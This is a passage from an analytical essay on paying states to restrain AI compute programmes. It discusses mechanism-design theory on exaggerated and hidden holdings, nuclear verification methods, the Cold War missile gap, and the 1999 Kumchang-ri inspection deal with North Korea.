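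Two applications in this literature come closer to payment for restraint. Aguirre and Beitia cite work by Sheriff on cutting emissions in politically influential industries. Countervailing incentives can appear if the more productive firms also lose more profit by cutting back, and whether a firm overstates or understates its productivity then depends on its true productivity. Laffont and Martimort's textbook describes Jeon and Laffont's model of a government that wants to shrink an inefficient public firm by paying workers to leave. The government does not know how costly each worker finds the job, and workers with low costs have better prospects in the private sector. In the versions the textbook presents, the government buys out fewer workers than it would if it knew their costs. Similarly, a payer that could not tell states apart might buy less restraint than it would if it could.

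### Why the middle may get a single deal

In Lewis and Sappington's model, one type of firm gains nothing by lying, and firms with slightly higher or lower costs would like to imitate it. To discourage this, the regulator wants to order less from the firms with slightly lower costs, which are tempted to exaggerate their costs, and more from those with slightly higher costs, which are tempted to understate them. But if it did both, firms with higher costs would produce more than firms with lower costs, and some would gain by switching contracts. The regulator's best option is to offer all the firms in the middle the same quantity at the same price. Laffont and Martimort report that Lewis and Sappington later used this result to explain inflexible rules.

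A payer for restraint might likewise do best to offer all medium-sized programmes the same terms. It would do so deliberately, knowing what it was giving up. The payer in the chip example meant to treat states differently, but ended up paying them all 100 because they all made the same false declaration.

Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (1995) found in *On Countervailing Incentives* that whether the best contract pools types depends on the shape of the agent's utility. Under some shapes, it gives every type different terms. Laffont and Martimort explain that in the regulation model, the regulator pools firms because the fixed cost falls faster and faster as the unit cost rises. If it fell more and more slowly, the regulator could give each type of firm different terms.

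The shape also determines who gets overpaid. Under Lewis and Sappington's assumptions, the types at the two ends earn rents and one in the middle earns none. Aguirre and Beitia describe a case in which types in the middle earn rents and those at the extremes earn none. Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, showed that types in the middle may receive no rent or even be left out of the deal.

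For AI, the relevant curve is probably the one showing how the value of staying out rises with the size of a programme. If the few largest programmes stand to win most of the benefits, that value rises at an increasing rate, and the theory suggests that separate terms could work. If each extra chip adds less than the one before, pooling is more likely. The value may also jump, for example when a state has just enough compute to train a frontier model. *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models* (Martimort and Stole, 2022) extends the theory to problems with jumps, such as those that arise when a supplier has to build capacity in large blocks. But there are no known estimates of the curve for AI programmes, so a payer could not yet use these results to choose its terms.

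Ruling out even one of the lies would help the payer. Krähmer and Strausz (2024), in *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*, took Lewis and Sappington's model and assumed that a firm could exaggerate its costs but not understate them, perhaps because understating them would bankrupt it. If the buyer rewrote the contract to take advantage of this, it always did better than when both lies were possible, because it no longer had to pay high-cost firms to be honest.

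### Giving up chips that do not exist

The chip example assumes that a state that declares more chips than it owns has to obtain the missing ones. Suppose the state with 20 units declares 200. It receives 400 and owes the payer 150 units. If it has to deliver them, it can hand over its own 20 and buy another 130. At 3 per unit, the 150 units cost it 450, so it would have done better to declare 50.

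Now suppose the state only has to report that it has dismantled the units. It loses nothing by surrendering 150 units that never existed, and it keeps the whole 400. If it declared 1,000 units it would make 2,000, and the more it declared, the more it would make. The large state can also declare 200 units, announce that it has scrapped 150, and keep all 100 of its real ones. The limit no longer restrains either state, and the payer is protected only by the size of its budget or by refusing to believe the declarations.

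Planned capacity is the extreme case, because a state that cancels a plan has nothing to hand over. A state gives up nothing by promising not to buy chips it was never going to buy.

Even delivery works only if the delivered chips are worth more than the payment. If the agreement accepted obsolete chips that cost 1 per unit, the small state could buy them, declare them and collect 2 for each. Delivery also does not prevent exaggeration below the limit. The small state did not have to surrender any chips when it raised its figure from 20 to 50, so inventing those 30 units cost it nothing.

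An electricity dispute in Ohio shows how quickly claims can shrink once they cost money. AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, had requests from 50 data centre customers for 30 gigawatts of power, according to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026). That is about three times New York City's peak demand. In July 2025, regulators ruled that data centres must pay each month for at least 85 per cent of the energy they said they needed, even if they used less (Insurance Journal, 2025). A developer that asked for too little would presumably lack the power to run its building, so developers now had reason to avoid both overstating and understating their needs.

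Before signing a contract, developers also had to pay for a formal study. The law firm Vorys put the fee at between $10,000 and $100,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of a data centre. Requests for about 13 gigawatts remained after that stage. When the utility showed developers their full financial obligations, they signed for only 5.6 gigawatts, less than a fifth of the original figure.

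Some of the missing 24 gigawatts may have been real projects rather than exaggeration, with developers who disliked the terms or missed the 45-day deadline for requesting a study. The starting figure of 30 gigawatts is also in doubt. AEP (2025), the utility's parent company, told the regional grid operator that the queue was 38 gigawatts. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the new rules in court, says the 30 gigawatts was always the utility's own speculative claim to the media and that the utility never used it for planning. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reports both sides. If the association is right, the utility itself exaggerated the demand. Either way, the demand claimed before anyone had to commit was several times larger than the demand developers were willing to pay for.

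The two temptations therefore restrain each other only when a single report determines both the payment and the surrender, and when each unit declared means a real loss for the state declaring it. Even then, they may only limit the size of the lies, as when both states declare 50.

### Where states differ from the model

The theory mostly treats private information as a single number, such as a firm's unit cost. A state has at least two relevant numbers to hide, its present stock and its real plans. Suppose the agreement pays 2 for each unit in a state's plans but applies the limit of 50 to its present stock. The state with 100 units can announce plans for 500, declare a stock of 50, and collect 1,000 without surrendering anything. Overstating its plans raises the payment and understating its stock avoids cuts, so the two lies no longer work against each other.

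Economists know less about cases with two private facts. Aguirre and Beitia mention two studies that found countervailing incentives in such cases, but left a general theorem to future research. *Screening with Product Mismatch* (2026) considers both how much quality buyers want and which version of a product suits them, but it derives both from one underlying number.

Laffont and Martimort analyse a firm that makes two products and has a private cost for each. When the two costs are strongly correlated, the best contract is almost as simple as it would be with only one private cost. Similarly, if states with large plans nearly always had large stocks too, a payer might lose little by basing the contract on the stock alone. But the correlation is likely to be weakest for countries that have announced ambitious programmes and built very little, which are also the countries with the most to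 gain from exaggeration.

Krähmer and Strausz's model, like most of this literature, also assumes that the payer commits to a contract before the other party reports anything, and then keeps to it. If the payer can change the terms later, honesty is risky. Suppose a state truthfully declares 100 units and surrenders 50, and the payer then lowers the limit to 20. The state must give up another 30 units, at a cost of 90. A state that expects this will understate its capacity from the start, however well the original terms were designed. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

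Jullien's earlier working paper, *Participation Constraints in Adverse Selection Models*, also examined contracts that survive renegotiation, which are those the two parties would not both want to change later. A payer that changes the terms alone is a greater danger. Laffont and Martimort assume that a court can enforce the contract and punish anyone who breaks it, but no court has that power over the United States or China. A new government could also refuse to continue payments its predecessor promised. Laffont and Martimort also leave out bargaining by letting the payer make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A state with a strong programme would probably make counter-offers, and exaggerating could help it bargain even if the final payment did not depend on its declaration.

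Finally, the model treats a state as one decision-maker that receives the money and bears the loss. Laffont and Martimort criticise older economic theory for treating the firm as a "black box" in the same way, without explaining how its owners get workers and managers to share their aims. But a state's finance ministry might receive the payment while the army or private companies lose the chips. The ministry would then want to declare as much as possible, while the chips' owners would want to hide them from both the ministry and the payer.

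A government could align these interests by sharing the payment. The state with 100 units would receive 200 for an honest declaration. If private companies owned the 50 units that it had to surrender, the government could pay them 150 and still keep 50. But it would have to know which companies owned the chips and what the chips were worth, and the companies would have reason to exaggerate their value.

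## Does a search for hidden work also expose exaggeration?

In the chip example, states with 20 and 100 chips could both declare 50 because nobody inspected them. Suppose inspectors ask each state to show every chip it declares. The state with 20 can no longer claim 50, because it has only 20 to show. The state with 100 can still show 50 and leave the rest undeclared.

A state can prove that it has at least a certain number of chips by showing them to inspectors. It cannot prove that it has no others by showing inspectors an empty room, because the chips could be somewhere else. Exaggeration should therefore be easier to expose than hiding, for things that already exist. But inspectors looking for hidden chips may never check whether the declared ones are real.

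### What nuclear inspectors learned to ask

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office for 28 years, explains how it came to treat correctness and completeness as separate questions. For about two decades, inspectors mostly verified what states had declared, one facility at a time. They looked for undeclared production at declared facilities, but not for undeclared material elsewhere. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 exposed the flaw in this approach.

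Over the next two years, the agency's member states confirmed that inspectors had to look for missing entries as well as false ones. In 1993 its board said it was essential to "verify the correctness and assess the completeness" of North Korea's first report. "Assess" is weaker than "verify", which suits the weaker evidence inspectors can get about completeness. To establish correctness, they can work through a list, counting items, measuring samples and comparing records with what they find. They have no list of what was left out, so they look for signs that something is missing by taking environmental samples and examining whether the country's nuclear activities make sense as a whole.

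If the agency finds no such signs, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. The IAEA acknowledges in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is impossible. It draws the broader conclusion much less often than the narrower one about declared material. For 2024, it drew the broader conclusion for 75 states. For 61 others that had granted the same additional access, it could confirm only that declared material remained in peaceful use. The EU (2026) later gave the figures as 75 and 63.

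What inspectors can establish depends largely on how far the state cooperates. The IAEA has contrasted South Africa, where a long process ended successfully, with North Korea, whose cooperation declined as inspectors found problems. The agency could not determine whether North Korea's report was complete. Critics have argued that inspectors should not try to prove a negative. Rockwood answers that they can still look for signs of hidden work, and that in Iraq in 2003 they did so and correctly found none.

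A search of this kind would do little to expose exaggeration. Suppose the state with 20 chips declares 50. Inspectors search the rest of the country for undeclared chips and correctly find none. The false figure goes undetected unless someone also counts the chips at the declared sites.

Some nuclear checks catch exaggeration because a state may exaggerate in order to hide. If it has secretly removed material from a site, it wants the site to look fuller than it is. The glossary's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another facility during an inspection, substituting dummy items, and overstating how much material has left the inventory, for example as waste. A state selling restraint could use the last method by claiming to have scrapped 30 chips that it still had. It would collect the payment and also remove the chips from its declared inventory. Inspectors who watched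 the scrapping could expose both the exaggeration and the concealment with one check.

### When a claim needs evidence

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied what a payer can achieve when evidence limits the lies that people can tell. Each party has a private type *θ* and a set *M*(*θ*) of claims that it is able to make. Without evidence, every type can make every claim. If *θ* is the number of chips a state owns, and it has to show whatever it declares, then

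*M*(*θ*) = all numbers from 0 to *θ*.

A state with 100 chips can present any evidence that a state with 20 can, so the larger state can imitate the smaller one, but not the reverse. *Implementation with Evidence* (Kartik and Tercieux, 2008) gives the example of workers who have to certify their output. They can certify less than they produced by keeping some of it back, but they cannot certify more.

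Suppose states have to show the chips they declare in the earlier example, with its payment of 2 per declared unit and its limit of 50. The small state declares 20 and receives 40. The large state still declares 50 and receives 100. The payer's bill falls from 200 to 140, but the payments still remove no chips. The payer can now recognise the small state, although a declaration of 50 could come from a state with 50 chips or with 5,000.

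The payer can then use money to discourage the remaining lie, which is hiding chips. As before, a payment of 4 per unit leads the large state to declare all 100, and the small state cannot inflate its own declaration unless it buys more chips. The payer removes 50 units and spends 480, twice what honest declarations would have cost at the original price. The evidence has not exposed the hidden chips, but it stops states from inventing chips, which makes an offer to buy the hidden ones less open to abuse.

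These results assume that inspectors can count chips exactly. Suppose instead that they cannot tell 20 chips from 30, or 30 from 40, but can tell 20 from 40. The payer wants to pay only states that own 30 or more. If it requires 30, a state with 20 can claim to have 30 and qualify. To exclude that state, the payer has to require 40, and a state with 30 must then falsely claim 40 to receive the payment intended for it.

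Green and Laffont found the same problem in an example with three types, which is retold in Strausz's *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (2017). Economists usually rely on the *revelation principle*, which holds that if a payer can achieve a result with some set of rules, it can also achieve it with rules under which everyone reports honestly. Green and Laffont showed that the principle holds when the possible lies are nested, meaning that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. An exact count of displayed chips meets this condition, but the blurred count does not, because 20 can pass for 30 and 30 for 40, but 20 cannot pass for 40.

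Strausz's remedy is to separate the claim from the evidence required to support it. A state with 30 chips truthfully claims 30, and the payer then asks for evidence a state with 20 could not produce. In this example, that is the evidence that would normally support a claim of 40, and the state can supply it without lying about its total.

Tests of ability are also lopsided. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, assume that anyone can fail a test on purpose but only some people can pass it. A piano test can therefore separate good pianists from bad ones if the prize is for passing, but not if it is for failing, because the good pianists will then deliberately play badly. Similarly, a high score can support a claim that an AI model is capable, but a low score is poor evidence that the model is weak when its owner benefits from it doing badly.

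Ball and Kattwinkel also show that imperfect tests can be useful. In their model of a seller checking which group a buyer belongs to, the best attainable result improves gradually as the checks become more accurate. A payer could therefore benefit from a test that catches only some exaggeration, if the state loses enough when caught.

### Plans, borrowed chips and imitations

Evidence stops exaggeration only if the state shows something real that it owns. A plan does not meet this condition, because any state can announce 200,000 chips, whether it owns 20 or 100,000. In Green and Laffont's terms, *M*(*θ*) again contains every claim. Contracts and deposits help to the extent that a bluffing state would find them expensive to arrange, but a state can cancel many contracts before spending much.

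Nuclear inspectors do receive information about plans. Under a rule the IAEA's board approved in 1992, a state has to submit design information as soon as it decides to build or authorise a nuclear facility. The previous deadline was 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The newer rule makes it harder to build a facility in secret, but it was not designed to find out whether a state intends to build everything it reports.

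If a state is paid to cancel a data centre, the site will be empty whether the state gave up a serious project or invented one. Inspectors could confirm for decades that the site was still empty without learning whether the payment had stopped a real project. In an ordinary construction contract, by contrast, an empty site would eventually expose a builder who never meant to build.

Borrowing creates a similar gap in physical evidence. Suppose the state with 20 chips can borrow 30 more during an inspection for 0.5 each. It spends 15, declares 50 and raises its payment from 40 to 100. Inspectors can make this harder by marking chips and counting at several sites on the same day. But if the lender is in a country outside the agreement, they may be unable to tell that the chips are on loan. If the lender is also selling restraint, the lender and the borrower could both be paid for the same chips.

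Inspectors have reason to measure equipment as well as count it, because a hall might contain obsolete chips or empty casings that a simple tally would include. Measurement need not be exhaustive to discourage this. The IAEA glossary gives the example of a check on fresh nuclear fuel that would have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a gross defect. Whether such odds are enough depends on the penalty. If a state caught with fake items loses only the payment for those items, it still has a strong incentive to try, because it keeps the payment when the fakes go undetected.

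### The fake warhead

The closest technical precedent is the dismantling of nuclear warheads. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) explains that inspectors need to be sure a state has not dismantled a mock object and kept the real warhead at a secret location. A state that did this would be exaggerating what it had given up while hiding what it had kept. Opening the warhead would show whether it was real, but it would also reveal military secrets, which many people argue the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids.

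Past agreements between Washington and Moscow mostly avoided the problem by verifying the destruction of missiles and bombers instead of warheads. New START, which expired in February 2026, counted only deployed strategic warheads, not stored warheads or shorter-range weapons, according to Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. Methods for authenticating warheads have therefore seen little use under treaties.

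One method is to check a few agreed *attributes*. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, describe a device that confirms that an item contains more than a certain mass of fissile material without displaying the mass. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such a system between 1996 and 2002. Its weakness is that the host knows the threshold. If the device requires at least 4 units of material and a real warhead contains 6, the host could remove 2 and still pass. A fake that contained the right material in the wrong form might also pass.

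Inspectors could instead compare each warhead with a *template*, a reference item they already accept as genuine. The comparison covers a detailed physical fingerprint, so a substitute is less likely to pass. But if the template is a fake, identical fakes will pass. Kowitt and colleagues suggest taking the template from a randomly chosen deployed weapon, presumably because a state would be reluctant to put dummies in its working missiles. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could similarly take reference chips from a data centre that was visibly in use.

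The fingerprint is secret, so the usual solution is an *information barrier*, a device that measures everything and displays only the result. Both sides then have to trust the device, but the host worries that it leaks secrets and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it. A modern chip contains millions of parts too small to check by X-ray, so Kowitt and colleagues built a device from about 500 ordinary electronic components, each large enough to examine.

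Their device works because different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies. A machine fires pulses of neutrons through the object, and each neutron's arrival time depends on its energy. The device counts arrivals in two agreed time windows and discards the rest. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness further obscures the result, so inspectors can compare two objects without working out what is in either. In the laboratory, repeated measurements of highly enriched uranium plates agreed and differed from those of depleted uranium plates, which stood in for a hoax. The researchers left open how the parties would certify the components and protect the rest of the equipment from tampering.

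A *zero-knowledge protocol* avoids recording the secret. Glaser and colleagues explain it with two bags of marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that the bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing how many. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks them. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob checks that the totals match. He learns that the bags held the same number, but the random marbles conceal what that number was.

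If the bags really held 30 and 25 marbles, Alice could cheat only by preparing a pair of buckets that differed by 5. Bob would fail to open that pair one time in ten. If they repeated the procedure, her chance of escaping detection both times would be one in a hundred. For warheads, neutron detectors replace the buckets, and both start with the same random counts. In computer simulations, the method exposed the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the substitution of lead. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) presents the method's main advantage as never measuring the sensitive information, so nobody has to hide it afterwards. But a match with the template proves that an object is genuine only if the template is genuine.

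All three methods examine only the objects the host brings. Suppose a state has 120 warheads, declares 100 and dismantles 50 under perfect authentication. The inspectors correctly accept all 50, and the state keeps 70 instead of the 50 that its declaration implies. Authentication can prevent payment for fakes and stop the state from secretly keeping warheads it claims to have destroyed, but it cannot reveal the 20 that the state never declared.

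### A device that answers only yes or no

An attribute test can check whether a warhead contains more than a minimum amount of fissile material. Inspectors under an AI agreement might instead check whether a state's computing capacity is below the limit. A device that showed only yes or no would appeal to governments and companies because it would reveal very little.

The device would also be useless against exaggeration below the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 and a state with 20 chips declares 45. The device outputs "yes" for any number from 0 to 49, so its output doesn't show whether the state has 20 chips or 45. At a payment of 2 per declared chip, the state receives 90 instead of 40. Stricter enforcement of the same limit would not help, because the state has not exceeded it.

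Even against hiding, the device covers only the chips that it measures. A state with 100 chips could move 60 elsewhere and get the same answer. Before accepting a yes for the whole country, inspectors would need some assurance that the device had measured all of the country's chips. They would not need that assurance to accept that a site contained at least 45 chips, because chips elsewhere could not make that statement false.

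Asking both whether a state has at least 45 chips and whether it has no more than 45 would come closer to settling the payment. But if both answers are yes, the inspectors learn the exact number, which the device was supposed to protect. A zero-knowledge method might instead confirm that a sealed declaration matches the count, and a trusted calculation could then determine the payment from that declaration. This would extend the warhead idea to AI, but it still would not find chips outside the count.

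### Which checks catch both lies?

The checks differ mainly in whether they examine particular objects or estimate a total. The comparison below covers only existing chips, because none of these checks can prove that a state meant to carry out a plan.

| Check | Exaggerated holdings | Hidden holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Count of declared chips | Exposes missing chips, though borrowed or fake ones may pass | Misses chips outside the declaration |
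| Authentication of surrendered chips | Exposes fakes | Exposes a swap, but misses undeclared chips |
| "At least the minimum?" | Exposes claims by states below the minimum | Misses them |
| "Below the limit?" | Misses claims below the limit | Exposes an excess only among the chips measured |
| Search for undeclared sites | Misses false entries unless it covers nearly everything | Exposes what inspectors find |
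| Independent estimate of the national total | Exposes a declared total that is too high | Exposes a declared total that is too low |

Inspectors can use an independent total of a state's chips to detect both hiding and exaggeration. If they know that a state has 20,000 chips, they can reject a declaration of either 15,000 or 25,000. But a state could hide some chips and overstate the number at its declared sites by the same amount, which would leave its declared total correct, so inspectors also need to count the chips at those sites.

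Arms control provides one way to build such a total. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the START I treaty let American and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors permanently monitor certain facilities. They could check every vehicle large enough to carry an item that the treaty limited. At a factory, these checks would show how much the other side could have added since monitoring began, but not how much it already had. New START dropped continuous monitoring at missile factories and relied more on periodic inspections and data exchanges.

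People with inside knowledge can expose exaggeration as well as hiding, though the known cases mostly concern hiding. Wasil and colleagues note that an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. An engineer could similarly report that a promised data centre had no customers and no chips on order. Inspectors would still have to check such reports, since defectors and opposition groups can also exaggerate.

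### The missile gap

The Cold War is a test case for whether a search for hidden weapons can also expose exaggeration. In July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet Union rejected this "Open Skies" proposal, which its leader Nikita Khrushchev regarded as a cover for spying. The Soviet Union had as much reason to conceal weakness as strength, and its refusal made it harder for outsiders to find hidden weapons or to discover that weapons it claimed to have did not exist.

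The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. Khrushchev used these achievements to support much larger claims. In November 1959 he said that one factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. Nobody was offering to pay him for restraint, but he wanted prestige and diplomatic leverage, so he had reason to make his arsenal look large, just as a state selling restraint would.

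American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Analysts relied partly on Khrushchev's claims and partly on their own judgment of what Soviet industry could build, and they overestimated how much effort the Soviet Union was putting into building missiles. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

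American U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956 and had found very few signs of deployed missiles. This did not settle the argument, because the planes had covered only part of the country. Their photographs would have looked much the same whether the Soviet Union had successfully hidden its missiles or was boasting about missiles it did not have. The US Air Force continued to give high estimates, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones.

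In August 1960, the first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The early Soviet missiles were so large that they depended on railways, and analysts therefore knew where to look. By September 1961, American intelligence had lowered its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The figure usually given today is about four operational launchers, so even the lowered estimate was too high.

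The search exposed the exaggeration, but only once it had covered most of the places where such a missile could be. AI chips are far smaller than missiles, and finding them from above depends on recognising the buildings and power supplies they use. The photographs also showed only what the Soviet Union had already built. Khrushchev's claim to a large missile force was false in 1961, but the country had the industry to build one, and by about 1970 it had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles.

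## Can a state be paid to show that a suspected site is empty?

In 1998 North Korea asked the United States for $300 million to let inspectors into a suspected nuclear site at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni), which turned out to be a set of empty tunnels. North Korea was trying to earn money by ending uncertainty, whereas the Soviet Union had gained influence for a few years by keeping outsiders unsure about its missiles. There is no known evidence that North Korea dug the tunnels to sell access. Still, the case shows that a state can profit from other countries' doubts without claiming to have anything.

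### Plutonium that did not match the declaration

North Korea had already misled inspectors once. In May 1992 it gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material and said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium, the waste and the declared history of the fuel were inconsistent with one another. The agency could not rule out that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, and could not tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

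Inspectors had checked the correctness of North Korea's declaration by examining what it showed them. They learned that the declaration was probably incomplete, but they had found no hidden material. They asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. In April 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement. A year later North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing the fuel's history.

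The United States and North Korea ended the crisis in October 1994 with a deal called the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its existing reactors and related plants. In return, an American-led consortium would supply two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material, and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the new reactors were ready. By 1999 the new reactors were expected to cost $4.6 billion, and South Korea and Japan had agreed to pay most of it.

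The buyers paid for a freeze at plants they knew about and left the question of the missing plutonium for later. North Korea did not have to satisfy the inspectors until it was due to receive the main nuclear components of the new reactors. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records that inspectors monitored the freeze continuously but were never able to verify the 1992 declaration. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium, a different route to a bomb. The consortium stopped its oil shipments, and by the end of the year North Korea had ended the freeze and ordered the inspectors to leave.

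### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

The United States was suspicious of Kumchang-ri for several reasons, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. Satellite photographs from 1989 showed tunnels and pipelines under construction. The military crew that had built North Korea's main nuclear complex was working there, and the amount of excavated soil suggested a space large enough for a reactor. Nearby dams could have supplied cooling water. When the press reported these findings in August 1998, members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil.

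North Korea denied that the site was nuclear and asked for compensation for access. In November the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, ruled out a "cash bribe" and said that the United States would not pay to find out whether North Korea was keeping its word, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 10 November, 1998* (1998). In December, newspapers reported that North Korea had dropped its demand for $300 million and would accept food instead. It repeated the demand in late January, although a few days earlier its negotiator had suggested that Washington could offer a "political, economic benefit in other form", according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 25 January, 1999* (1999).

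The United States and North Korea reached an agreement on 16 March 1999. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site* (1999) reprints their joint statement, in which North Korea "has decided" to provide access and the United States "has decided" to improve political and economic relations. The statement does not say that either decision was made in return for the other. The American step was a farming project to increase North Korea's potato harvest.

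Fourteen Americans were in North Korea from 18 to 24 May and spent 20 to 22 May at the site. They measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, walking through them several times on a route they had planned themselves. The official account in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) describes tunnels that were mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The United States concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a plutonium separation plant, and that its layout was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor. But FAS's *Kumchangni* notes that, with substantial changes, the site could house a nuclear plant in future. A second visit in May 2000 found the tunnels unchanged.

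### Was the food a payment?

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States had not agreed to compensate North Korea for access, and officials described the food aid as humanitarian. North Korea was in a famine that had killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and the United States had been sending it food for years. But in private, American officials clearly linked the food to access to the site, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Move Closer on Site Access*.

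The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government spending for Congress, reported both interpretations in *U.S. Bilateral Food Assistance to North Korea Had Mixed Results* (2000). American officials told the GAO that the food was humanitarian, but that the North Koreans saw it partly as given in return for allowing the inspection. The GAO also cited a report by Congress's research service, which described the agreement as an exchange of access for at least 500,000 tons of new food aid. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea to Open Suspected Arms Site to the U.S* (1999) quotes Benjamin Gilman, the Republican who chaired the House committee on foreign relations, as saying that the administration had provided almost 600,000 tons "to gain access". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* puts the American total for 1999 at 600,000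 tons, after the United States announced 400,000 tons the day before the inspectors' trip began.

| Tons of food | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Food for workers under the project agreed in April 1999 | GAO |
| At least 500,000 | New aid reportedly promised in return for access | Congress's research service, cited by GAO |
| Almost 600,000 | Food that Gilman, in March 1999, said had bought access | Los Angeles Times |
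| 600,000 | All American food aid for 1999, as of May | Arms Control Association |

The last two figures cannot refer to the same food, because Washington announced two-thirds of the 1999 total after Gilman spoke. Washington had given 500,000 tons in 1998. If it would have given that much again anyway, the access agreement brought North Korea about 100,000 extra tons, the same amount as the April project. The effective payment was larger if Washington would otherwise have given less.

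NTI values the 600,000 tons at about $300 million, which would mean that North Korea got its original asking price in food. That estimate is probably too high. GAO put all American food aid since 1995 at nearly $400 million, and the aid for 1998 and 1999 alone came to 1.1 million tons. If the food cost about the same per ton in both years, the 600,000 tons were worth at most about $220 million. The potatoes added little, because the first harvest produced only about 3,000 tons of a possible 8,400 to 12,600, and most of them were in poor condition.

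Gilman worried that other governments would start charging the United States for proof that they were complying with agreements. Washington may have been sincere in describing the aid as humanitarian, but that risk depends on whether other governments believe North Korea got more food because it was under suspicion.

### What certainty is worth

An invented example shows how a visit to an empty site could be worth $300 million. A payer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a site contains a hidden programme, which would cost it $1.5 billion if it went undetected. Its expected loss is

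0.2 × $1.5 billion = $300 million.

An inspection that settled the question would therefore be worth up to $300 million if finding the programme let the payer prevent the whole loss, or up to $150 million if it let the payer prevent only half.

The price depends on what the payer believes is at the site, which may have little to do with what is there. If more digging raised the payer's suspicion to 40 per cent, the same inspection would be worth $600 million. A state could spend $50 million on a suspicious tunnel and make a large profit by opening it to inspectors. This would have the same effect as overstatement, even if the state truthfully denied having a programme. Inspectors would confirm that the tunnel was empty without learning why the state had dug it. Under an AI agreement, a heavily guarded building with a large power supply might raise the same doubts.

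The calculation also assumes that one visit would show whether there was a hidden programme anywhere in the country. A critic quoted by CBS News (1999) pointed out that the Pentagon had reportedly identified 12 other North Korean sites it wanted to visit. If the 20 per cent chance in the example were spread equally over 13 sites, with a programme in at most one of them, each site would have a 1.5 per cent chance of having it, and a visit to one would be worth about $23 million. If inspectors found that site empty, the chance of a hidden programme somewhere would fall only from 20 to about 19 per cent.

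### If the offer gives the answer away

In December 1998, an American official said that North Korea's agreement in principle to allow access "suggests that there probably isn't anything there", according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 15 December, 1998* (1998). By March, the administration and its critics both expected the inspectors to find nothing. If states offered to open a suspected site only when it was empty, the payer could infer from the offer that the site was empty and save the cost of the visit.

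But the offer is good evidence only if the payer is likely to accept it, because a state with something to hide might make the same offer if it expected nobody to come. Suppose such a state would gain 100 if the payer trusted it without checking, and lose 1,000 if inspectors caught it. It would do better to bluff whenever it thought the chance of a visit was below about 9 per cent.

An offer is also weak evidence of what the site contained earlier. North Korea had several months to prepare for the visit, and sceptics pointed to satellite pictures showing more vehicles and people at the site beforehand. The bare rock was still fairly strong evidence that nobody had removed a plant. Inspectors might have learned much less from an empty building, since lorries can carry away computers and leave few traces.

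Washington had two further reasons to want the visit even if it expected empty tunnels. Congress would fund the fuel oil only if the president certified that North Korea was not doing nuclear work outside the 1994 deal, and an inspection would support that certification better than an inference from North Korea's behaviour. American negotiators had also obtained the right to return. In the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999), Rubin explained that they had wanted repeat visits because the first one might find an unfinished site whose purpose was still unclear.

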